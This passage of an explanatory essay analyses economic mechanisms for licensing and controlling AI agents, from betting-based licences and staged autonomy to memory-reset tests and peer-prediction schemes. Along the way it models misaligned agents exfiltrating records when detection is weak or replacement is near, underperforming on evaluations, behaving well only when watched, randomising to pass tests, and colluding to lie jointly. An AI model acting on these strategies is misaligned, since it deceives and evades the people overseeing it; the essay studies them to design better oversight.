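For the other direction, Singh and colleagues use the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, a standard result in geometry. If a compliant distribution *Q* is outside a closed, convex set, some way of scoring the evidence gives *Q* a higher average than any member of the set. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, no non-compliant provider averages more than 0.8, and *Q* averages 0.9. With a fee of 15, the regulator can offer a licence worth 7 plus ten times the score. The best non-compliant provider expects 15 and gains nothing after the fee, while a provider with distribution *Q* expects 16. The regulator adds one such licence to the menu for each compliant distribution.

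Many rules set a threshold on a metric. A licence can enforce such a rule at every threshold if the metric meets a technical continuity condition and is quasi-convex, meaning that a mixture of two agents never scores higher than the better of the two. Any metric that is an average meets both conditions. For example, if one phone-sales agent deceives two customers per thousand and another deceives four, an even mixture deceives three, so mixing them cannot bring a provider below a limit of one.

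### When two bad models make a good average

Singh and colleagues use a test with three possible results to show how a rule can fail. The regulator bans three distributions of those results: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider has three models, each producing a different banned distribution, and sends every query to one of them at random. Each result then has a probability of one third, which the rule doesn't ban. In a simulation, a regulator that compared the provider's results with each banned distribution granted a licence, because the results matched none of them. A regulator that tested against all mixtures of the three distributions left the provider with no reason to apply.

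Fairness rules can fail in the same way. Suppose the phone retailer's agent may offer discounts, and the regulator requires the shares of two customer groups who are offered one to differ by less than 60 percentage points. One model offers a discount to 80 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, and another does the reverse. Each model breaks the rule with a gap of 70 points, but a provider that chooses between them at random with equal probability complies, because it offers discounts to 45 per cent of each group.

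Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way to bypass regulation, but whether it is ethically compliant depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is equal chances, the mixture achieves it, since every customer has a 45 per cent chance of a discount regardless of group. Mixing can also help the customers a rule is meant to protect. Suppose one model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other, and a second model does the reverse. Alternating between them raises the worse-served group's accuracy from 60 to 77.5 per cent.

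But a rule against discrimination may concern how the agent makes each decision. When the first model turns down a customer from group B, the customer's group is probably the reason, and it hardly helps that customer that another model would have discriminated in their favour. The equality also holds only while the choice of model is random. If the provider uses one model in the morning and the other in the evening, there is a gap of 0.7 at any time of day. On this view the mixture is not compliant, and the regulator should ban it explicitly.

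The problem also arises when a regulator imposes several requirements together. Suppose fewer than 1 per cent of conversations may contain a false price, and fewer than 10 per cent may end in a needless transfer to a human. Each limit on its own is a threshold on an average, so a licence can enforce it. Now consider two models and their even mixture:

| | False prices | Needless transfers | Compliant? |
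|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.5% | 2% | No |
| Model Y | 0.1% | 16% | No |
| Even mixture | 0.8% | 9% | Yes |

An agent is non-compliant if it breaks either limit, so the set to exclude is the union of two convex sets, which need not be convex. Any licence that deters both X and Y also deters the mixture, and with it any honest provider whose single model produces the same results as the mixture. If there is such a provider, the regulator must either exclude it or admit at least one of X and Y.

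### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ban the closed convex hull of the non-compliant distributions, which adds every mixture of them to the banned set. In the two-limit example, the fraction of the false-price limit that a provider uses plus the fraction of the transfer limit it uses must then be less than 1. A model with 0.4 per cent false prices and 4 per cent transfers has a total of 0.8 and is allowed. The honest provider, with rates of 0.8 and 9 per cent, has a total of 1.7 and is excluded. The wider ban excludes half the combinations that the original limits allowed.

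This remedy would be absurd for the discount rule. If the test covers equal numbers from each group, the hull contains every model whose two discount rates add up to between 60 and 140 per cent. The regulator would exclude an even-handed model that offered discounts to 45 per cent of both groups, and admit only models that offered them to less than 30 per cent or more than 70 per cent of all customers tested.

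The other remedy is to use a measure that licences can enforce. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the accuracy of the worst-served group with a weighted average of accuracy across groups. But with equal weights, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other scores 77.5 per cent. It would pass a 75 per cent threshold without any mixing, and the worse-served group would be no better off.

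A regulator that considers mixtures acceptable can also look at several answers together. The theorem applies to whatever the regulator counts as one piece of evidence, which in the examples so far was a single answer. Suppose instead that the regulator draws two independent results from the provider with three models, and that its licence is worth 22.56 if the results differ and nothing if they match. Two results from any one of the banned models differ 66.5 per cent of the time, so the licence is worth 15.00 to that model's provider, the same as the fee. Two results from the mixture differ 66.7 per cent of the time, so the licence is worth 15.04.

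This licence deters providers of the three banned models and attracts providers of the mixture, though only just. A provider that picked one model at random and used it for both answers would gain nothing. So if the agent's answers are independent, a rule of this kind is easier to enforce than it first seems. The regulator must still decide whether it wants to let mixtures in, which is the harder question.

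### A licence built from a pass mark

The simplest licence is worth *R* if the agent passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the test fee is *C*, the licence deters non-compliant providers whose probability of passing is at most *C*/*R*. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, in thousands of dollars, this threshold is 6 per cent. A non-compliant provider that passes 6 per cent of the time gains an average of 15 per attempt, which only covers the fee. Applying repeatedly doesn't help, because the provider would need about 17 attempts on average to pass, and the fees would total 250, the full value of the licence.

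The earlier exam of 2,995 conversations, which an agent passed if it made no false statement about price, meets this condition. An agent at the limit of one false statement per thousand conversations passes 5 per cent of the time, so its provider expects to lose 2.5 by applying. An agent that makes one false statement per 2,000 conversations passes only 22 per cent of the time, but the expected value of its licence is about 56, so its provider applies.

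If the market is worth 1,000 instead of 250, the agent at the limit pays a fee of 15 to take the same exam and can expect a licence value of 50. The regulator could raise the fee to 50, or it could keep the fee at 15 and reduce that agent's pass rate to 1.5 per cent by lengthening the exam to 4,198 conversations. The better agent would pass the longer exam 12 per cent of the time, for an expected value of about 120, which is still far more than the fee. Testing software is cheap, so a longer exam would usually be easier on small providers than a higher fee.

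A regulator can also set too strict a standard. In a toy example from Singh and colleagues, the fee is 15 per cent of the value of the market. When the regulator makes the test very strict, even compliant providers pass less than 15 per cent of the time, so none of them apply.

A pass-or-fail licence also suits the provider, at least in a simple case. Bates and colleagues assume that there is only one non-compliant distribution and let a compliant provider choose any deterrent licence. To maximise its expected profit, the provider picks one that pays either the full cap or nothing. The licence pays out when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under the provider's own distribution than under the non-compliant one. This is the classical likelihood-ratio test, with the false-positive rate set to *C*/*R*.

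### Betting on one answer at a time

Singh and colleagues also give a licence whose value changes after every answer, so that the regulator can collect evidence over time. After *n* answers it is worth

π*ₙ* = min{*C* × (1 + λ₁(*h*(*z*₁) − τ)) × … × (1 + λ*ₙ*(*h*(*zₙ*) − τ)), *R*}.

Here *h*(*zᵢ*) is the score for answer *i*, and the rule requires an average score above τ. The provider sets λ*ᵢ*, the size of its bet, before it sees the score. The bet cannot be negative, since a bad provider could otherwise profit by betting on its own failures. It also cannot be so large that a factor falls below zero.

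Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the agent must be right more than 80 per cent of the time. The provider pays 15 and always bets λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Calculation | Licence value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 15.00 |
| 1: correct | 15 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 16.50 |
| 2: correct | 16.50 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 18.15 |
| 3: wrong | 18.15 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) | 10.89 |

A provider that bet λ = 1 would have reached 21.60 after two answers and fallen to 4.32 after the third.

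An agent that is right exactly 80 per cent of the time multiplies its licence by 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, so the licence's expected value stays at 15, and no choice of λ can raise it. For a worse agent, every positive bet lowers the expected value. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies its licence by 1.05 on average. Because losses compound, the licence typically grows by about 3.5 per cent per answer and takes around 80 answers to rise from 15 to 250.

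When the limit is one false statement per thousand, the largest allowed bet multiplies the licence's value by 1.001 after each clean conversation and reduces it to zero after a single false statement. The value reaches 250 after about 2,800 clean conversations. A pass-or-fail exam has to be equally long for a pass rate of 6 per cent. With a smaller bet, the licence takes longer to reach 250 but keeps some of its value after an occasional false statement.

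Bates and colleagues studied a similar arrangement for drug trials, in which the company recruits patients in batches and may stop at any time and keep the licence it has earned so far. In their simulations, the company's profit was comparable to that from a single trial, and sometimes significantly higher, because it could save on trial costs.

### What the experiments tested

Singh and colleagues tested a licence on Waterbirds, an image dataset for training models to tell water birds from land birds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the water birds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. They trained one model in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, and treated it as non-compliant. They trained a second with Group-DRO, a method that minimises error in the group where it is highest, here birds against an unusual background. The regulator's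 banned set consisted of all mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing.

This experiment used the likelihood-ratio form of the licence, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. The regulator used the first 300 results to find the member of the banned set closest to the provider's model. After that, the Group-DRO model's licence grew to the cap, while the other model's licence never recovered the fee. The difference came from images such as water birds on land. On ordinary images, neither model gained much over the regulator's baseline.

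The result is encouraging, but the regulator had the unusual advantage of having built the banned set from the same kind of model it wanted to catch. A model that relied on some other irrelevant feature, such as the photographer's watermark, could fall outside the set and would then count as compliant. A provider could also mislead the regulator about the closest banned model by behaving differently during the first 300 results.

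The fairness experiment simulated yes-or-no decisions for two groups. One group got a yes 10 per cent of the time. The other got a yes more often, and Singh and colleagues varied the gap between the two rates. Providers bet on pairs of decisions, one from each group, and the licence grew when the two decisions agreed and shrank when they differed. In results averaged over 30 runs, providers stayed out when the gap was 0.5 and began to take part when it was 0.45.

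The main text calls a gap of 0.5 borderline non-compliant, but the appendix defines non-compliance as a gap of 0.6 or more and calls 0.5 borderline compliant. By that definition, the licence deterred a provider that it should have attracted. (The two parts of the paper also disagree about the simulated gaps, listing 0.4 and 0.6 in one place and 0.3 and 0.6 in the other.)

The appendix attributes the error to the substitute measure, the rate of disagreement between pairs of customers. This rate overstates the gap between groups because two customers can get different decisions by chance even when their groups have no gap. Too few samples may also have played a part. If the decisions are independent, rates of 10 and 60 per cent produce disagreement in 58 per cent of pairs, just inside the limit of 0.6, so the licence should still grow, but slowly.

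A limit of 0.6 is also very lenient, since it allows a model to give positive decisions to 10 per cent of one group and 69 per cent of the other. With a limit of 0.1, the substitute measure would fail badly. A model that gives positive decisions to 45 per cent of both groups is exactly fair, but its decisions disagree in 49.5 per cent of pairs, so its provider would stay out.

The regulator could fix this by scoring two independent pairs at a time. For each pair, it would count yes as 1 and no as 0 and subtract the first group's decision from the second's. It would then multiply the two differences. The average of that product is the square of the gap, so it is 0 for an exactly fair model and 0.01 for a model with a gap of 0.1, whichever group the model favours. Since the rule is now a limit on an average, the betting formula can enforce it.

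### What the provider knows and what it wants

Singh and colleagues' two experiments tested image classifiers and simulated decisions, not AI agents. Their proof for the betting licence assumes that the answers are independent and come from a fixed distribution. In a sales conversation, each reply depends on the ones before it, so the regulator would probably have to treat each conversation as one piece of evidence.

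The deterrence condition works on providers that know their agents are non-compliant, and many providers won't know. Suppose a provider thinks its agent has only a 10 per cent chance of being compliant. Compliant agents pass 80 per cent of the time and non-compliant ones 6 per cent. With the cap of 250, the expected value of a licence is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 15 = 33.5, more than twice the fee, so the provider applies. If many providers are in this position and judge their chances correctly, 40 per cent of the licences go to non-compliant agents. Reducing the non-compliant pass rate to 0.5 per cent would bring that share down to about 5 per cent, but the providers would still apply, so the regulator would be relying on the test rather than the fee to keep non-compliant agents out.

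Other work on principal-agent hypothesis testing has begun to relax this assumption. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes the distribution behind the evidence as only "possibly known to the agent". In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), neither side knows the truth, but the applicant has a private estimate of the probability that its product is bad. The regulator offers contracts at different prices so that the applicant's choice reveals something about that estimate. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also studies an applicant with private beliefs. It identifies a critical pass mark that a regulator can compute efficiently, and shows that the regulator's errors move in a consistent direction on either side of that mark. The model was checked against public data on drug approvals.

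Singh and colleagues' two conditions also assume that providers care only about expected profit. Bates and colleagues prove that deterrence still works if providers dislike risk, because a bet that doesn't pay on average is even less attractive to a cautious firm. But risk aversion may also discourage compliant providers from applying. Applying is profitable on average for the provider whose agent errs once in 2,000 conversations, but the agent fails the exam almost four times in five, and a start-up may not be able to afford the likely loss. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses the decision to apply when applicants have different attitudes to risk. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents. A firm close to bankruptcy is harder to deter, because it may accept a losing bet if winning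 would save it.

A provider that switches to a cheaper model after the test keeps the full value of its licence. The regulator could respond by continuing the bets on real customers' conversations, so that a worse model loses value over time. But the provider chooses the size of each bet, and one that had switched models would bet nothing, so the regulator would have to set a minimum bet.

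## What changes when the agent acts repeatedly and keeps learning?

A minimum bet on real conversations would keep the licence at risk for as long as the agent is in service, so the agent's conduct would affect its later terms. Bergemann, Koh and Morris do not model this effect, since their agent reports once and acts once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, a theoretical paper by the economist Guoqiang Tian, models a similar sequence repeated over many periods. The designer can use evidence from each action to set the next period's terms. The agent's type can also change between periods, for instance because the provider has retrained the agent.

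### What an agent can do, may do and can prove

An agent's capability is the set of actions it can carry out, and its authorisation is the set of actions the designer permits. The agent can choose only actions that are in both sets. The phone retailer's account agent might be able to copy the customer database but lack permission, or have permission to rebuild accounts but lack the ability. The designer can change the authorisation every day in response to what it has observed, without any retraining.

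Tian also distinguishes verification from monitoring. Verification determines which claims an agent can support, as in the tests that a weak agent could not pass. Monitoring uses logs, audits or customers' complaints to produce evidence about what the agent is like or what it has done. One evaluation can serve both purposes, but a retailer with a perfect entrance exam may still not know what its agent did after passing it.

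### Access tomorrow as a reward for conduct today

Suppose the account agent has to export records to do its job, so the retailer cannot block exports. Each month the agent could also copy that month's new records to an outside server, and doing so is worth 5 to it. A month of access is worth 1, and the agent values each month at 0.9 times the month before. If it is never cut off, its future access is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

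The retailer has a 60 per cent chance of detecting an improper copy from the logs, and if it does, it withdraws the agent's access for good. The agent gains 5 by copying and loses 9 if its access is withdrawn. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so it doesn't copy. If the chance of detection were only 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 4.5 and the agent would copy.

The threat weakens if the agent knows when a new version will replace it. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, it copies the records in each of its last five months, because it has too little future access to lose. Providers replace their models often, so this is a serious limitation.

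The threat of losing access also works only if the agent's objective includes future outcomes. An agent whose objective ends with the current conversation has no reason to avoid losing access later. Tian assumes that the designer and the agent discount the future at the same known rate, but a real designer would have to find out its agent's rate.

Future access can discourage good performance too, as when a high score leads to restrictions. In another of Tian's examples, the evaluation measures the agent's performance perfectly, but the designer uses the result only with probability ω. When it does, each point of performance lowers the agent's chance of deployment by ν. Deployment is worth *B* to the agent, which discounts it by δ because it comes later. Underperforming by *x* costs the agent *x*²/2 now, so the best shortfall is

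*x* = δ*B*ων,

unless that would take its performance below zero.

With δ = 0.9, *B* = 2 and ν = 0.3, an agent whose true capability is 0.9 scores 0.36 if the designer always uses the result. If the designer commits to ignoring half the results, the agent scores 0.63. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the agent has less reason to underperform in the second. The gap between true capability and score is the same for every agent that scores above zero, so the designer could also correct for it, but would need to know how much the agents value deployment.

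### Three costs and the case for staged autonomy

Tian identifies three costs of controlling an agent over time. One is the information rent from the two-cost example. In a repeated relationship, the agent's initial type helps to predict its later types, so the agent can also earn rent in later periods from what it knew at the start.

When agents can understate their type but not overstate it, strong agents can receive extra surplus, called a verification rent. If agents could lie in both directions, preventing both kinds of lie would fix how quickly an agent's surplus rises with its type. When tests stop weak agents from posing as strong ones, a mechanism can give strong agents more surplus than that rate allows without giving weak agents a way to claim it.

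The name is a little misleading, because ruling out some lies cannot in itself make the designer worse off. Any mechanism that keeps agents honest when they can tell every lie also works when they can tell fewer. (A diagram in the paper ranks the designer's payoff with one-sided verification no higher than its payoff without it, which looks like the wrong way round, though Tian warns against general comparisons.)

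The cost of hidden action is value the designer loses, not a payment to the agent. The designer loses it because the available evidence and incentives are not enough to get the agent to do everything the designer wants.

Tian uses these costs to argue for staged autonomy, in which an agent gets limited freedom at first and more later. In his example, the agent's type η is the value it places on each unit of autonomy. The designer chooses the amount of autonomy *q*, such as how many accounts the agent may edit without approval, and recommends how intensively to use it. The agent privately chooses its actual rate of use *a*.

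Suppose that, before payments, the designer's payoff is 2*qa* − *q*²/2 and the agent's is η*q* − 10(*a* − 0.6)². The agent therefore prefers a rate of 0.6, while the designer wants more use as autonomy grows. The initial type is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and half of its influence persists from one period to the next. Payments can change the agent's marginal incentive to use its autonomy by at most 2.

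For an agent whose type starts at 0.2 and happens to stay there, Tian's formulas give these results:

| Period | Autonomy if nothing were hidden | Cut due to hidden information | Cut due to hidden action | Autonomy granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.50 |
| Much later | 1.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.60 |

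Because of hidden information, the designer cuts the agent's autonomy by 1.25 × (1 − η₁) × 0.5^(*t*−1) in period *t*, where η₁ is the initial type. The designer does this to save rent, as the regulator did when it bought less effort from the high-cost firm. The initial type matters less over time, so cutting autonomy saves less rent and the designer cuts it less.

The cut due to hidden action grows in this case. More autonomy makes intensive use more valuable to the designer, but the designer cannot offer an incentive stronger than 2, so from the second period the agent uses its autonomy less than the designer would like. To solve this, the designer would need stronger incentives, perhaps based on better evidence of what the agent does, because waiting doesn't help. Tian points out that autonomy need not rise steadily, because the type and the available incentives can change from period to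 period.

The cut due to hidden information shrinks only because the agent's type changes; the designer never learns to trust the agent. If a model's parameters and instructions stay fixed, the initial type keeps its full influence, and the cut would remain at 1.00 in every period. For such a model, a better reason for staging is that monitoring can gather evidence about the model over time. Tian's general framework allows for this, but the staged-autonomy example leaves it out.

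The designer could also extend autonomy one kind of task at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegating every decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular decisions to a capable but misaligned AI can still be worthwhile. The retailer might therefore let its agent correct billing errors on its own long before letting it issue refunds.

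### Payment, permission or training signal

The agent in Tian's example can pay the designer for its autonomy, but a language model has no money. "Rewarding" a model could mean paying its owner, giving the agent a permission or applying a training signal, and these work quite differently.

A payment to the provider or the retailer doesn't change the model until that company decides to change it. A permission changes what the agent can do next but not its objective, so it works as an incentive only if the agent expects the permission to help it achieve that objective.

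A training signal, such as the customers' choices between sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment, changes the model's parameters even if a high score isn't part of its objective, and the change may give it a different objective. In Tian's model, this kind of change is part of how an agent's type changes from one period to the next, which Tian takes as given. The rewards the designer chooses are added to the payoff of an agent that already has an objective.

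Zeng and colleagues suggest that regulators could borrow from reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that incentive compatibility compares what an agent of a given type would get from honesty and from lying, while training changes the agent's type. The comparison can still predict where training will lead, because a learner that tries both options often enough should end up choosing the one with the higher average score. But a learner responds to the scores it has received so far, which may differ a lot from the true average.

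Suppose the provider of the phone-sales agent uses the earlier fine as a training signal. Each false statement that wins a sale scores 80, but a checker catches one in twenty and subtracts 2,000 each time. The average score is −20, so an agent acting on that average would stop making false statements. But after 20 false statements, there is a 36 per cent chance that the checker has caught none of them. After 100, there is a 26 per cent chance that their total score is positive, in which case training would have encouraged them.

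If the checker instead caught half of the false statements and subtracted 200 each time, the average penalty would be the same, but the chance that 100 false statements had produced a net gain would fall to about 2 per cent. A company that cares only about average profit would treat the two penalties as equal, but a learner responds much more reliably to the smaller, more frequent one. Frequent checks are also easier during training, when the provider can examine every reply.

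The harder problem is that training rewards only what the checker can see. An agent that has stopped lying gets the same score as one that lies only when nobody is checking. Penalizing deception during training might therefore remove the agent's aim of deceiving customers, or it might teach the agent to behave well only when it is being checked.

Recent research gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. Tian cites Needham and colleagues (2025) on models' awareness of being evaluated, and Korbak and colleagues (2025) on the importance and fragility of monitoring. Jang and colleagues found that models can resist training. This work is evidence that models have some of the abilities they would need to hide an objective from training, but a provider can't infer from it what a particular penalty has done to its own model.

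Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to follow an incentive-compatible rule where the provider can check the results, but it offers much less assurance about conduct the provider cannot check, which is where the regulator most needs the incentives to be effective.

### Paying an agent that is still learning

A designer may not know what reward an agent needs, and the agent may not yet know what its options are worth. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a designer and an agent that both learn while they interact. The agent's actions affect both parties' rewards and the situation they face next. The designer can offer a payment for each action. Helou proposes a two-phase mechanism.

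In the first phase, the designer searches for the smallest payment that gets the agent to take each action in each situation. Suppose the account agent prefers a quick repair to a careful one by 3, and the designer knows only that the difference is between 0 and 8. The designer offers 4 for careful repairs over a batch of episodes, and the agent mostly accepts. It then offers 2, and the agent mostly refuses, so the difference is between 2 and 4. Each further batch halves the range, and after ten batches in total the designer knows the right payment to within about 0.008. The designer repeats each offer over a batch of episodes because an agent that is still learning sometimes makes mistakes.

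In the second phase, the designer can get any action by offering the payment it has estimated. It then runs its own learning algorithm to find which actions are best for the two parties together. Helou proves that, under certain conditions, the average loss compared with the best possible joint outcome shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss over *T* episodes grew in proportion to *T*^0.6, the average loss per episode would be about 0.025 after 10,000 episodes and 0.004 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

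One condition is that the agent learns well enough for its average loss from poor choices to shrink towards zero. Another is that every situation comes up often enough for the designer to learn from it. Without the first condition, an agent that looked further ahead might haggle by refusing every offer below 6 during the search, so that the designer would pay it 6 instead of 3 from then on. This is the old problem of the firm that claims to have high costs. Helou's first condition avoids it by assuming that the agent does not turn down that many good offers.

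Helou's simulation supports the more modest claim that changing a training signal can change what a program learns. A simple learning program moves along a line towards a goal and can choose a fast route that pollutes, a slower one that pollutes less, or a detour that reduces the pollution. Without a subsidy, it mostly takes the fast route. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, pollution falls and the joint outcome improves. Because the simulation does not include the two-phase mechanism and the program learns directly from the subsidy, the result does not show that an already trained agent would respond to an offer.

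*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) considers a designer that sees the agent's choices but never its rewards. The designer has to infer how much the agent values each option from the offers it accepts. If the agent chooses the quick repair despite a bonus of 2 for the careful one, it seems to value the quick repair at least 2 more than the careful one. If it switches at a bonus of 4, the difference seems to be at most 4.

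An agent that is still learning will sometimes choose wrongly, so the inequalities inferred from its choices can contradict one another. Dogan and colleagues use linear programming to find the values that violate those inequalities least. The designer offers the incentives that look best on current estimates and occasionally experiments with others. They prove that the designer's average loss again shrinks towards zero, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses, provided there is a suitable limit on how often the agent chooses wrongly. They also assume that the agent is not trying to learn how the designer works.

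In both papers, the agent's underlying values stay the same while the agent learns about them. If a provider retrains its agent and changes its objective, the designer's estimates go out of date and the designer has to start the search again. The incentives are also transfers, so the agent gains whatever the designer gives up. Access to a database, however, may be worth much more or much less to the agent than what the retailer gives up by granting it.

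### Tests that the agent cannot remember

A designer can also reset an AI agent's memory between repeated tasks. In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen study a designer that cannot pay, punish or restrict the agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. The designer first runs *N* tests that look exactly like the real task. The agent knows the rules but remembers none of its earlier choices, so it cannot tell a test from the real task.

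An aligned agent always behaves well. A misaligned agent gets *R* if it misbehaves in the real task, −1 if it behaves well there, and 0 if the designer doesn't deploy it. Its behavior in tests affects its payoff only through the designer's decision to deploy it. Suppose the designer deploys only agents that behave well in every test. A misaligned agent then gets 0 if it always misbehaves, because it is never deployed, and −1 if it always behaves well. It does better by choosing at random each time whether to misbehave.

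If it behaves well with probability *p*, it passes all the tests with probability *p*^*N*, and its expected payoff is

*p*^*N* × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*].

This is highest when

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 1, the results are:

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent behaves well in each task | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
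| 10 | 45.5% | 0.04% |

A misaligned agent behaves better in each task as the number of tests grows, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But it is still less likely to pass every test, because there are more of them to pass. If half of all agents were misaligned, about 5 per cent of those that passed three tests would be misaligned.

An agent with more to gain from misbehaving is harder to catch. With *R* = 9, a misaligned agent passes ten tests 13 per cent of the time and thirty tests about 1.6 per cent of the time. But because deployment is worth so much to it, it is also willing to behave well more often. A designer that can commit to its rule may therefore prefer to deploy such an agent. The designer can run many tests and require good behaviour in just under 90 per cent of them, which gets even the misaligned agent to behave well in the real task with a probability close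 to 90 per cent. If good behaviour is worth 1 to the designer and bad behaviour is worth −1, deploying this agent is worth about 0.8.

The designer could instead leave the agent's memory alone and keep the number of tests secret by choosing it at random. This works about as well if the designer can commit and runs enough tests. Without commitment, it fails because the agent will certainly misbehave once it has passed the largest possible number of tests. The designer knows this and would not deploy an agent it already distrusted, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage.

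The tests do not have to copy the real task perfectly. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that, with enough tests, the designer can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly if every clue an agent might see in deployment has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. A single clue that never appears in testing can make the screening fail, because an agent could behave well until it saw that clue. For the account agent, such a clue might be a payment that really reaches a bank, or six months of its own notes about the same customers. The retailer would have to fake both in some of its tests.

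## Can several agents be made to keep one another honest?

If a retailer cannot make its tests realistic enough, it could run a second agent alongside the first and have each check the other. Kolt objected that the second agent may fail in the same ways as the first. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* contains three such schemes. Like the paper's model of a single agent, they assume that agents respond to rewards.

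### Scoring an agent on its forecast of another

Suppose the retailer uses two sales agents with similar training, so if one is compliant, the other probably is too. A compliant agent puts the probability that its peer is compliant at 0.8, and a non-compliant agent puts it at 0.4. The designer asks each agent whether it is compliant and treats "compliant" as a forecast of 0.8 about the peer and "non-compliant" as a forecast of 0.4. It then fines the agent the square of the difference between this forecast and the peer's own report, which counts as 1 for "compliant" and 0 for "non-compliant".

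If the peer is honest, a compliant agent has these expected losses:

- If it tells the truth, it loses 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.
- If it claims to be non-compliant, it loses 0.8 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.

Lying costs the agent 0.16, which is the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.4. If lying also brings it a gain of 4, the designer has to multiply the fine by at least 25 to deter it. The same multiplier deters a non-compliant agent that would gain 4 by posing as compliant, since its expected loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. (The paper's score also counts the forecast that the peer is non-compliant, which doubles the cost of lying and halves the multiplier to 12.5.)

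Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that this works for any finite number of types, provided that no two types of the same agent hold the same beliefs about the others. To control actions as well as reports, the designer again prohibits every action it does not prescribe. It also adds a reward that cancels whatever the reported type would gain or lose from the prescribed action, so an honest agent is indifferent to what the designer prescribes. With two or more agents, the designer can therefore get any behaviour the agents are capable of, even if no test can stop one type from posing as another.

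The designer must know what each type believes about the others and have free, unlimited rewards to give. If the two beliefs in the example were 0.80 and 0.75, the multiplier would have to be 1,600.

The idea comes from auction theory, where Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that an auctioneer can often take bidders' entire surplus when their private valuations are correlated. The auctioneer offers each bidder a bet on the others' reports that, on average, breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for a dishonest one. In the two-cost example, if a second firm had correlated costs, a bet on that firm's report could reduce the low-cost firm's rent from 8 to zero. Real auctioneers rarely know bidders' beliefs precisely enough to design such bets, and bidders cannot pay unlimited losses, so Bergemann, Koh and Morris call their own result a benchmark.

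They also cite an experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) that doesn't use a table of beliefs. An expert model estimates how likely one model's answer is, given another's, and scores are calculated from those estimates. Qiu and colleagues used the scores to rank pairs of answers and trained a model on the rankings. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost when it was fine-tuned to deceive.

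### When both agents lie

The proof shows that honesty is an agent's best policy if the other agent is honest. Suppose instead that both sales agents always say "compliant". With a multiplier of 25, each pays a fine of 25 × (1 − 0.8)² = 1. If both were honest, a compliant agent would expect to pay 4 and a non-compliant one 6, so both types are better off when both agents always say "compliant". An agent that said "non-compliant" while the other still said "compliant" would pay 9. A higher multiplier makes deviating even more expensive.

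The regulator could replace some of the peers' reports with verified facts. But to make a non-compliant agent confess while its peer keeps saying "compliant", it would have to verify more than two-thirds of the peer's reports, however large the multiplier, and a regulator that could verify so many agents would have little need for their reports on one another.

The paper's own example has a similar weakness. In the retailer's case, two agents inspect an account. If the account needs rebuilding, both see a fault. If it doesn't, only one of them, chosen at random, mistakenly sees a fault. The two cases are equally likely, both agents like rebuilding, and the retailer wants a rebuild only if both see a fault. If the other agent is honest, each agent's expected score is 2/9 higher, before scaling, from honesty than from lying. But the same rewards support another equilibrium, in which one agent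 always reports a fault and the other never does. The retailer then never rebuilds an account, which is a mistake half the time. Bergemann, Koh and Morris leave the design of mechanisms without such equilibria to future work.

Using copies of one model makes the problem worse. Two copies with the same instructions may tell the same lie without communicating, because each can expect the other to answer as it does. They may also make the same honest mistakes. If both misread a certain kind of bill, their reports agree, and a score based on agreement rewards the error.

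### Tying one agent's reward to another's action

The designer can also reward agents for what they do, without asking them anything. Suppose two agents each choose how large a repair to make, and both know the right amount, θ. One prefers to exceed it by 0.2 and the other to fall short by 0.2. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which. Without rewards, the agents choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2, and the designer's total squared loss is 0.08.

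If the designer fines each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their repairs, the agents move towards each other. They stop at θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, because an agent that moved any further from its preferred repair would lose more than it saved on the fine. The designer's loss falls to 0.0008, and a heavier fine would reduce it further.

A plain fine produces the right answer only because the midpoint between the agents is θ. If the second agent's bias were −0.4, they would meet near θ − 0.1. Bergemann, Koh and Morris solve this with a different reward schedule for each agent. The designer must see both actions but need not see θ. The designer must also know the curve that links the two biases, for instance that the second is always minus twice the first. In equilibrium, the remaining difference between the repairs then reveals both biases, and the schedules correct for them.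 This equilibrium is unique, which rules out the joint lie that undermines peer scoring.

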